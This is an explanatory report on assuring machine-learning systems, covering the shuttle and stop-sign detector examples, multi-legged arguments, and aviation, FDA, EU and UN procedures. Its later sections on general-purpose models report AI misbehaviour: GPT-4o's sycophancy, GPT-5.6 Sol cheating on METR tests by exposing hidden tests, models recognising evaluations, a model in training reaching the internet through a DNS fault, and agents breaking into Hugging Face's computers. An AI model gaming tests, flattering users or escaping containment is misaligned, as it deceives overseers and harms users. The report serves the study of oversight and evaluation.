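| Learning | The choice of model and the way of training it | Pick the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| Verification | Performance on data that the developers have not used | Extra images of fog, poor light and half-hidden signs |
| Deployment | Performance on the vehicle's own hardware | Repeat the tests after compressing the network |

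Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it draws boxes around them. A score of 0.90 alone does not show that the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames, so the developers have to demonstrate the connection. The limit on false signs allows them in just under 1% of frames, or nearly six a minute at ten frames a second, so the rest of the vehicle's software would have to ignore isolated errors.

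The template for the learning stage joins product and process evidence under one claim:

- The development of the trained model is sufficient.
  - The selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data. *Evidence: test results.*
  - The development approach is sufficient.
    - The type of model is appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*
    - The model's parameters are appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*
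    - The development process is appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*

The developers use the internal test data to decide whether a model is ready for release. A separate team keeps the verification data and uses them afterwards. The template for that stage includes a claim that this team worked independently of the developers.

The layout alone shows that three claims about the process depend on one log, so all three would be weaker if somebody wrote that log from memory at the end of the project. It also shows that the test results and the development approach support different claims, and that the conclusion needs both. If an assessor were 90% sure of each claim, the chance that both were true could be as low as 80%. Adding a necessary claim to an argument therefore makes an existing doubt visible, and never makes the conclusion more certain.

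The claim about data matters most, because it covers the training data, the internal test data and the verification data together. In the stop-sign example, the developers have German images from a different camera, which they describe as comparable to the vehicle's. They remove signs that Britain does not use and add synthetic images of heavy rain because they have too few real ones. The verification team may likewise alter existing images when it cannot find real ones of rare conditions. If both teams used the same program to draw the rain, and real rain looked different, the detector could learn the artificial rain and then pass a test on it, because the two teams' evidence would share a fault even though the teams were independent.

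Engineers have used AMLAS for a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an automatic braking system for cars and a wildfire alarm, among others. Applying it to a prostate cancer system already in clinical use led the developers to revise their hazard analysis. The software could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had listed during design. These projects show that people can apply the method and that it sometimes prompts useful questions, but not that assessors who use it make better decisions. Paterson and colleagues say their own evaluation is still under way. How developers should choose precise safety measures and justify their data also remains open.

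### When a second body of evidence helps

Assessors often hope that a second body of evidence will do more than complete an argument. In a multi-legged argument, each leg supports the same claim by a different route, so one can still hold if the other is wrong. The British nuclear regulator's two-legged approach relies on this idea. Such an argument resembles the use of several versions of a program and has the same weakness, because the legs may fail together.

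Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined the idea in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, using a mathematical model of an argument about an idealised safety system, with a testing leg and a verification leg. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the verification leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. In other cases, a wholly favourable second leg reduced confidence. They did not claim to know how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

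The shuttle can illustrate both results. Suppose the assessor, before seeing any evidence, thinks the claim about the detector is equally likely to be true or false. The chances of passing each check are as follows, with all figures invented.

| Check | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Process audit | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Product tests | 0.95 | 0.20 |

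Assume that the results are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. This means that among detectors that meet the limit, those that pass the audit are no more likely than the rest to pass the tests, and the same holds among detectors that do not. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(true | both pass) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

The tests alone would have raised the assessor's confidence to 83%, so the audit cuts the doubt from 17% to about 7%.

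Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the data do not represent the streets where the shuttle will run. Perhaps the company filmed only in summer, when people wear lighter clothes. In that case the claim is false, but both checks pass anyway. The auditors find the records in order, and the testers use more images from the same summer. With the original figures applying to the other 90%, the calculation becomes

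P(true | both pass) = (0.9 × 0.4275) / (0.9 × 0.4575 + 0.1) ≈ 0.75

Here 0.4275 and 0.4575 are the top and bottom of the first fraction. The doubt has grown from 7% to 25%.

| Result | Confidence if the checks are independent | Confidence with a 10% chance of the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Audit passes, no tests yet | 75% | 63% |
| Tests pass, no audit yet | 83% | 69% |
| Both pass | 93% | 75% |
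| Audit fails, tests pass | 40% | 40% |
| Audit passes, tests fail | 16% | 16% |

The last two rows do not change because, in this simplified example, a detector with the shared fault never fails a check. A failure therefore rules the fault out. Two passes make the fault more likely, and the chance that the data are unrepresentative rises from 10% to almost 20%.

More tests of the same kind do little good. If a third check had the same pass rates as the tests and missed the same fault, passing it would raise the assessor's confidence from 75.2% to 77.6%. A fourth pass would lower it to 77.5%, and a fifth to 76.7%. A good detector has a 5% chance of failing each new test, whereas one with the shared fault is certain to pass, so a long run of passes eventually becomes slight evidence of the fault. This is a simple example of the kind of reversal that Littlewood and Wright found.

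Checking the data directly would help much more. Somebody could film the actual route in November and compare the new images with the old ones. Suppose this comparison has a 95% chance of a favourable result if the data are representative and a 20% chance if they are not. A favourable result would then raise confidence from 75% to 89%. An assessor with money for one more investigation should spend it on this comparison instead of on a larger sample of summer images.

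Shared assumptions are more common in trained systems. A mistake in requirement R7 would mislead both the reviewers and the testers of the engine interlock, but a marine engineer can read R7 and object. The detector's developers usually draw the training and test data from one collection of images, so a fault in that collection can affect almost everything an assessor sees, even if each image looks right on its own.

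The assumption that both checks always pass is deliberately pessimistic. A good auditor might notice that every image dates from July. If the audit caught unrepresentative data half the time, confidence after two passes would be 83% instead of 75%. Nobody can measure most of these probabilities for a single project, so the final percentage deserves little trust. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on most.

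### Turning confidence into a decision

The 75% figure is the assessor's confidence that the detector's miss rate is no higher than one in 500, not a failure rate. To decide whether the shuttle can run, the assessor also has to consider how high the miss rate might be if that claim is false.

Suppose it would then miss one pedestrian in 50. Taking the limit itself as the rate when the claim is true, the average is

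0.75 × 1/500 + 0.25 × 1/50 ≈ 1/155

Even with 93% confidence, the average would be about one in 314, still well above the limit. At 75% confidence, most of the expected misses come from the possibility that the claim is false, so reducing that doubt would help more than making a good detector slightly better.

Under the assumptions of the earlier hazard calculation, an average miss rate of one in 155 would cause more than three times the tolerated number of collisions. The company could lower the speed limit so that an undetected pedestrian has at most about a one-in-33 chance of being hit, instead of one in ten. It could also put an attendant on board, run only on streets where it has checked the data, or delay the service. If the route includes a school, the owner may reject all of these options.

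The average does not reflect a risk that matters to a public authority. Every shuttle in the fleet has the same network, so there is a 75% chance that all of them meet the limit and a 25% chance that none do. These possibilities will not balance out over many journeys, because a bad detector would go on missing one pedestrian in 50 until somebody noticed. Starting with two shuttles instead of 20 would limit the harm during that time but would also slow the collection of evidence.

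When the checks disagree, the assessor should find out why before combining their results numerically. If the audit failed because the developers could not produce a labelling manual, a second team can check the labels by relabelling a sample. If it failed because test images had leaked into the training data, the test result is worthless and the 40% in the table is far too high.

### How aviation limits the claim

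The aviation industry is starting with claims that are easier to support. In August 2025 the committee writing its new standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented the draft to American regulators. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a known answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies to equipment on aircraft and on the ground. Developers must still analyse the hazards of the whole function first, and they cannot use the standard if the result calls for anything stricter than Level C.

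Aviation rules usually allow a failure with major effects, the worst that Level C covers, at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years with one copy or under four years with ten. Demonstrating the rate required for catastrophic failures would take one copy hundreds of thousands of years. The restriction to Level C therefore makes it practical to test the claim directly, at least if the test conditions are realistic, and process evidence no longer has to support a failure rate too low to measure.

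The ban on learning in service also means that the model in the aircraft is the one the testers examined. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace explained that his company freezes a model once it has verified it, after which the same input always produces the same output. Ford also said that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. The draft standard gives more attention to process, and its objectives become more demanding as the effect of a failure gets worse.

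The committee had planned to publish in June 2026. A first ballot at SAE, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Guidance on use cases and on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. An assessor in October 2026 therefore has no final text to apply.

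No learned function with an important safety role seems to have won approval either. The nearest candidate was a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of other aircraft. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), a favourable account of the company, Daedalean was aiming for Level C certification, with the American and European regulators reviewing the system together. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a runway-overrun warning to come first and traffic detection later. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025, but none appears to have been announced since. Ryan, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the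 Cockpit*, was still reporting demonstrations in September 2026.

Collins Aerospace and the FAA worked together for more than a year to agree on what evidence the company should provide for its network that recommends cruising altitudes. The agreement does not certify the finished product, so the network is not an exception.

### Watching for unfamiliar inputs and drift

Approval is based on the conditions the developers declared, and those conditions may change. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it runs and can trigger an immediate response, such as switching to a simpler system. In offline monitoring, people look for wider changes that make the original requirements unsuitable.

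As a simple online check, the shuttle can score each new image with a density model of the training data and slow down if the score is as low as those of the rarest 1% of training images. The shuttle will lose some time, because about 1% of ordinary images will also make it slow down.

The same scores can reveal drift, a gradual change in the inputs. Suppose the monitor normally flags 1% of images, or about 10 in 1,000, counting one image from each encounter. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 4 and 16. If the monitor flags 30 in 1,000 one month, something has changed, perhaps because the lens is scratched or the town has replaced its street lamps.

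The detector may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and it can miss a child in a familiar-looking one. Some changes do not affect the images at all. If the council decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, the old images remain typical of the streets, but some of their labels become wrong. Only people who know about the decision can discover this, so offline monitoring has to cover it.

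The miss rate itself is harder to monitor, because the shuttle cannot report a pedestrian it has not detected. The company could look for cases where the radar detected somebody and the camera did not, and ask people to label a random sample of the recordings. Even if it found every miss, they would accumulate slowly. A fleet of 20 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would have about 6,000 encounters a year at one every ten hours, and 12 misses at the permitted rate. If the company investigated whenever it found 19 or more misses in a year, it would have a false alarm in about 4% of years and would detect a doubling of the miss rate about 87% of the time, but only after a year of additional risk. An online check is much faster, though it measures something less important.

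### Why a retrained model is a new product

The usual response to drift is to collect new data and retrain. But retraining can change a network's behaviour unpredictably, as the experiments with 100 copies of a language model showed, and the earlier test result applied to weights that the company no longer uses.

The company can still use the recordings from the earlier tests, but it needs to run the new network on all of them because the old result does not apply to that network. If 1,500 independent encounters still produce no misses, the result supports the limit of one in 500 for the new network too, provided that nobody used those recordings to train it or to choose between candidates. The recordings become less independent each time the company reuses them.

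Replaying recordings works for a detector because its output does not alter the images. It works less well for a network that steers. If the new version turns a metre earlier than the old one, the camera's view would differ from then on, but the recording contains only the view from the old version's path. The company would need to make new journeys or use a simulator, in which case it would also have to support the claim that the simulator is accurate.

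Years of trouble-free service are the hardest evidence to transfer to the new network. They may show that the company's hazard analysis was sensible and that its sensors last, but they do not show how the new network performs. The fleet of 20 would need three months to collect 1,500 new encounters, so a company that retrains every month would replace each version before it had finished testing it in service.

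Regulators have known about the problem since at least April 2023, when an advisory subcommittee urged the FAA to say how developers of certified systems should update a model when their training and test data change. In an industry research project, AVSI asked how much retraining is needed after a change to the sensors or the network's structure. On the panel that Evans described, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, hoped for periodic updates without full recertification but said that regulators and industry still had to define how to do this.

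A change of computer can also require reassessment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires applicants who change the platform that runs the network to analyse which objectives to reassess. AMLAS likewise applies its deployment stage to every update. In the stop-sign example, the weights lose some precision when the network is compressed for the car's small processor, so the developers repeat the verification on that processor. This takes much less work than reassessing a retrained network, since they can compare the compressed version with the original.

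### Agreeing on changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot, Congress gave the agency a narrower power that suits retraining better. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it first submits a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For software that looks for tumours in scans, the plan might allow retraining once a year on images from new types of scanner. The protocol would state where the new images will come from, who will label them, how the developers will keep test data separate, and what score the new version must achieve. If a version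 misses that score, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changing the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

This divides the work sensibly. The FDA judges the process of change once, while it can still object, and every new version must pass a product test against a figure fixed in advance. Pre-Cert would have relied on an appraisal of the firm, whereas the plan covers one device and a limited set of changes.

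The manufacturer still runs the tests and decides whether the result meets the target. Each update is also another chance for a bad version to pass, as each submission was in the sleep monitor example. A plan for many updates should therefore require more than 95% confidence for each, or give the manufacturer a way to restore the previous version quickly.

### European and UN procedures

Conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act also combines evidence about process and product. The provider of a system the Act classes as high-risk must have a quality management system, manage risks, control its data and document the system's accuracy and robustness. In most of the listed uses, such as recruitment and education, providers check their own compliance. For some biometric systems, an outside body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. That body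 can ask for the training and test data, and must carry out its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, goes through the existing assessment for that product.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's arrangement. These rules do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment in July 2026 had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

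UN rules for cars separate the two kinds of assessment more clearly. Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous attention. The approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety and examines its safety analysis. Testers then drive the vehicle on a track and on public roads. A more general regulation for automated driving would add a full safety case and reports from vehicles in service. A UN working party endorsed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote planned for June. New UN regulations normally take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so manufacturers could not expect to use this one before early 2027.

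| Procedure | Process | Product | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | FDA reviews the protocol for data, retraining and testing | Manufacturer tests each version against an agreed target | No new submission if the change stays within the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider or outside body checks quality management | Provider or outside body checks the documentation, including test results | New assessment after a substantial modification |
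| UN Regulation No. 157 | Authority audits safety management | Testers drive the vehicle on a track and on roads | Manufacturer seeks an extension if an update affects the approval |

The road tests are the most direct product evidence in the table, but they are short. If a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path once every ten hours, a tester who drove for 100 hours would see ten such encounters. Ten successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about one in four. The authority therefore still depends on the manufacturer's much larger body of test results and on an audit of how the manufacturer produced them.

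## Assessing a general-purpose model

The shuttle's detector has one job on known streets, so its assessor can set a limit on missed pedestrians and count encounters. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single job. The same model may correct a school essay for one user, repair software for another and advise a third whose marriage is ending.

### Unlimited uses and no fixed sample

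The shuttle company could limit its operating domain by declaring that its vehicles would not run in snow. A chatbot's developer can forbid some uses but cannot list the subjects that users will raise, so the chatbot's operating domain has no clear boundary. The developer also cannot derive one acceptable failure rate from a hazard analysis, because the harm from a wrong answer can range from a spoiled quiz to a poisoning.

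Testers also have no stable population of cases to sample from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year before. A sample of conversations from that earlier year would have contained too few requests for such advice.

Even a random sample with no harmful conversations would support only a weak claim about a widely used model. Suppose testers draw 3,000 real conversations at random and find no harm. By the testing rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation a week, there could still be up to 500,000 harmful conversations weekly at that rate. To lower that limit to 500, the testers would have to judge 3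 million conversations and find no harm. The calculation also does not apply to deliberate misuse, because somebody who wants help with a crime will rephrase the request until the model provides it.

Assessment is easier for an organisation that uses the model for one task. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters can collect past letters, decide which omissions would be dangerous and check the model's summaries for them. But the results would not help a law firm, and the hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

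### Principles without pass marks

Some developers publish documents about how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Its principles include honesty, and it discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI rewards models in training for answers that follow the Model Spec, and staff who know the document well try out each new version of a model.

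An assessor can use a document like the Model Spec to argue that a particular answer is wrong. But "avoid sycophancy" is much less precise than requirement R7, which specified exactly when the engine interlock must cut off the fuel. To turn it into an acceptance criterion, the developers would have to choose the test conversations, decide who judges the answers and set the share of answers that may fail. They would also have to decide how much worse it is to flatter a user than to contradict one needlessly, as the shuttle's developers had to weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms. The Model Spec is therefore a partial specification, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests behind them.

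*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability levels for the most serious risks, covering biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at either level, and must also have them while developing a Critical model.

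Like integrity levels, these levels call for more protection as they rise. However, nobody has attached a tolerated accident rate to them, so people have to judge how much protection is enough. The assessor also has to measure what the model can do before knowing which level applies, and the result can depend heavily on how the assessor measures it.

### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that programmers had fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the old code, and has to write a fix. It passes if its code passes tests that it cannot see.

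OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing the faulty ones, but abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

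| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests check corrections to three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Various |

OpenAI chose to audit 138 problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362.

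The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

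Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model could score 80.9% by solving about 97% of the other problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, or by solving only about 89% of the others and passing 31 of the faulty ones from memory.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which its checks had found less memorisation. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit also found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. If that report is right, an assessor should ask for an audit of any benchmark before relying on it, just as the shuttle's assessor had to check the labels.

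### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 the non-profit research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks of different lengths. METR summarises such results as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same method. In one task it made trial submissions with hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

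| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 20, although they are based on the same attempts by the same model. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated does not solve the problem, because METR then has no results for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

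METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted to finish properly. Someone worried about what the model could do to a company's computers might learn more from the cheating, since finding and exploiting a weakness in a test takes skill. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in the field.

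The model also reasoned about the test environment while METR was testing it. Some models can recognise, at least part of the time, that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that looks for signs that models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, mentions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) earlier work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected how models behaved.

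This undermines any limit on the failure rate calculated from a count of successful tests, because the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 60% of 3,000 test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,200 provide evidence about ordinary use, and they support a limit of one failure in 400 instead of one in 1,000. The testers would not know how many conversations the model had recognised.

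METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behaviour it found, because the cheating was easy to see and OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A clean result would then have two explanations, as a long run of passes did for the shuttle's detector. METR does not think testers can tell the two apart by examining a model just before release, and says that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

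### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI has described in detail one release that went wrong without any cheating. After launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, it made several large changes to the model's personality and helpfulness. For the April 2025 update, it trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that scored well on several signals, including correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec.

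OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed its use of fresh data and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it published no experiment that separated their effects.

The update then went through the usual review.

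| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in use | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No problem reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

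None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but had not made that research part of its release process. When good test results conflicted with the unease of a few experts, its managers relied on the results.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

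The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured users' approval and sycophantic answers please people. The developers had also trained the model partly on users' approval. The shuttle's detector had the same problem when the people who labelled its training and test images overlooked the same child. Adding more users to the trial would have made the result more precise but just as misleading.

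An auditor who asked whether OpenAI had a review process and had followed it might well have been satisfied. Tracing each principle in the Model Spec to a test would have shown that one principle had no test. An assessor of the engine interlock would have done this tracing routinely.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also conceded that its tests would miss some problems, which would emerge only in use. That may be tolerable when the company can withdraw a model in a day, but withdrawing it does not undo decisions people have already made on its advice.

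### Safety cases before training continues

Developers have since begun to write down more of their process, partly because the law requires it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to a California law on advanced AI and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI applies the framework to its released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get round human oversight.

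A framework describes what a company intends to do for all its models, whereas a safety case has to show that it has done enough for one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to the context in which the system is deployed. For a chatbot, that context is hard to define because users keep changing it. It is easier to define during training, when the developer controls what the model can access.

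OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover only training, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

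The argument has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developers contain and monitor the model. For instance, developers should review the training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating. They should also measure how often models recognise a test, and set a level at which work must stop. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Incident investigators also need tamper-proof records of what the model did.

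*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the rules for review. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a serious alarm in time, training stops automatically. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is true.

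The dissenting report is a good idea and resembles the search for doubts in CERN's assurance case. It is weaker than the independent assessment that British nuclear inspectors expect, because its writer works for the same company.

Much of such a safety case concerns the equipment around the model. Nobody can specify every good answer, but an assessor can test a requirement such as "the model cannot reach the internet". The test may show that the requirement is not met. On 20 September, eight days before the proposal, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a central control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, and an assessor could time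 this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the training system. Even if they fail, a later model may find a route that none of them tried. The company also reported holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. A process that has held back a model deserves more trust than one that never has, but outsiders still need to see the argument for a later approval to judge whether it is justified.

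### What outside auditors get to see

In September 2026 OpenAI and five other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor of controls mainly checks process, such as whether the alarm that should stop training works and whether anybody has switched it off.

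On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Most of their work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
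| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR and Goodfire will mostly examine the product, though at an unusually early stage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Such a review in April 2025 might have found that a test for sycophancy was missing. Apollo Research will examine both the product and its training, asking whether models have tried to undermine their developers and whether training rewarded them for doing so.

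In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the evaluators' work but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An assessor of conventional software would start a process audit with that check.

Other critics object to the limits on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

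The objection matters because an auditor who sees only what the company has selected may just be certifying its paperwork. Guerra and Sheridan could tell a disciplined developer with lost records from a careless one by learning how the people had worked, and informal messages are an obvious source for that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted access to code and equipment comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's October 2026 proposal.

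Assessors need time as well as access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

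The new assessors have some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research may also describe the limits on its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what an employee has said. METR had less protection in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

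Even a limited audit can establish facts that no test of the finished model would show. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoided training models against their written reasoning. Such training might have taught a model to write harmless reasoning while planning something else, which would have misled testers who read it. An auditor can check the training records to see whether a company trained a model this way. The finding helps testers decide how far to trust their own evidence, as facts about the testers' methods did for the missile software.

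### Deciding when stricter checks begin

By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules.

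OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ]

The text consists of N pieces, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the ith piece before seeing it. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.

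Unlike SWE-bench, the measure has no answer key that could be wrong, but it brings back other difficulties. Suppose one model divides a text into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 16, and another divides it into 200 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. Both gave the whole text the same probability, since 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰, but the second appears far better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' figures, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.
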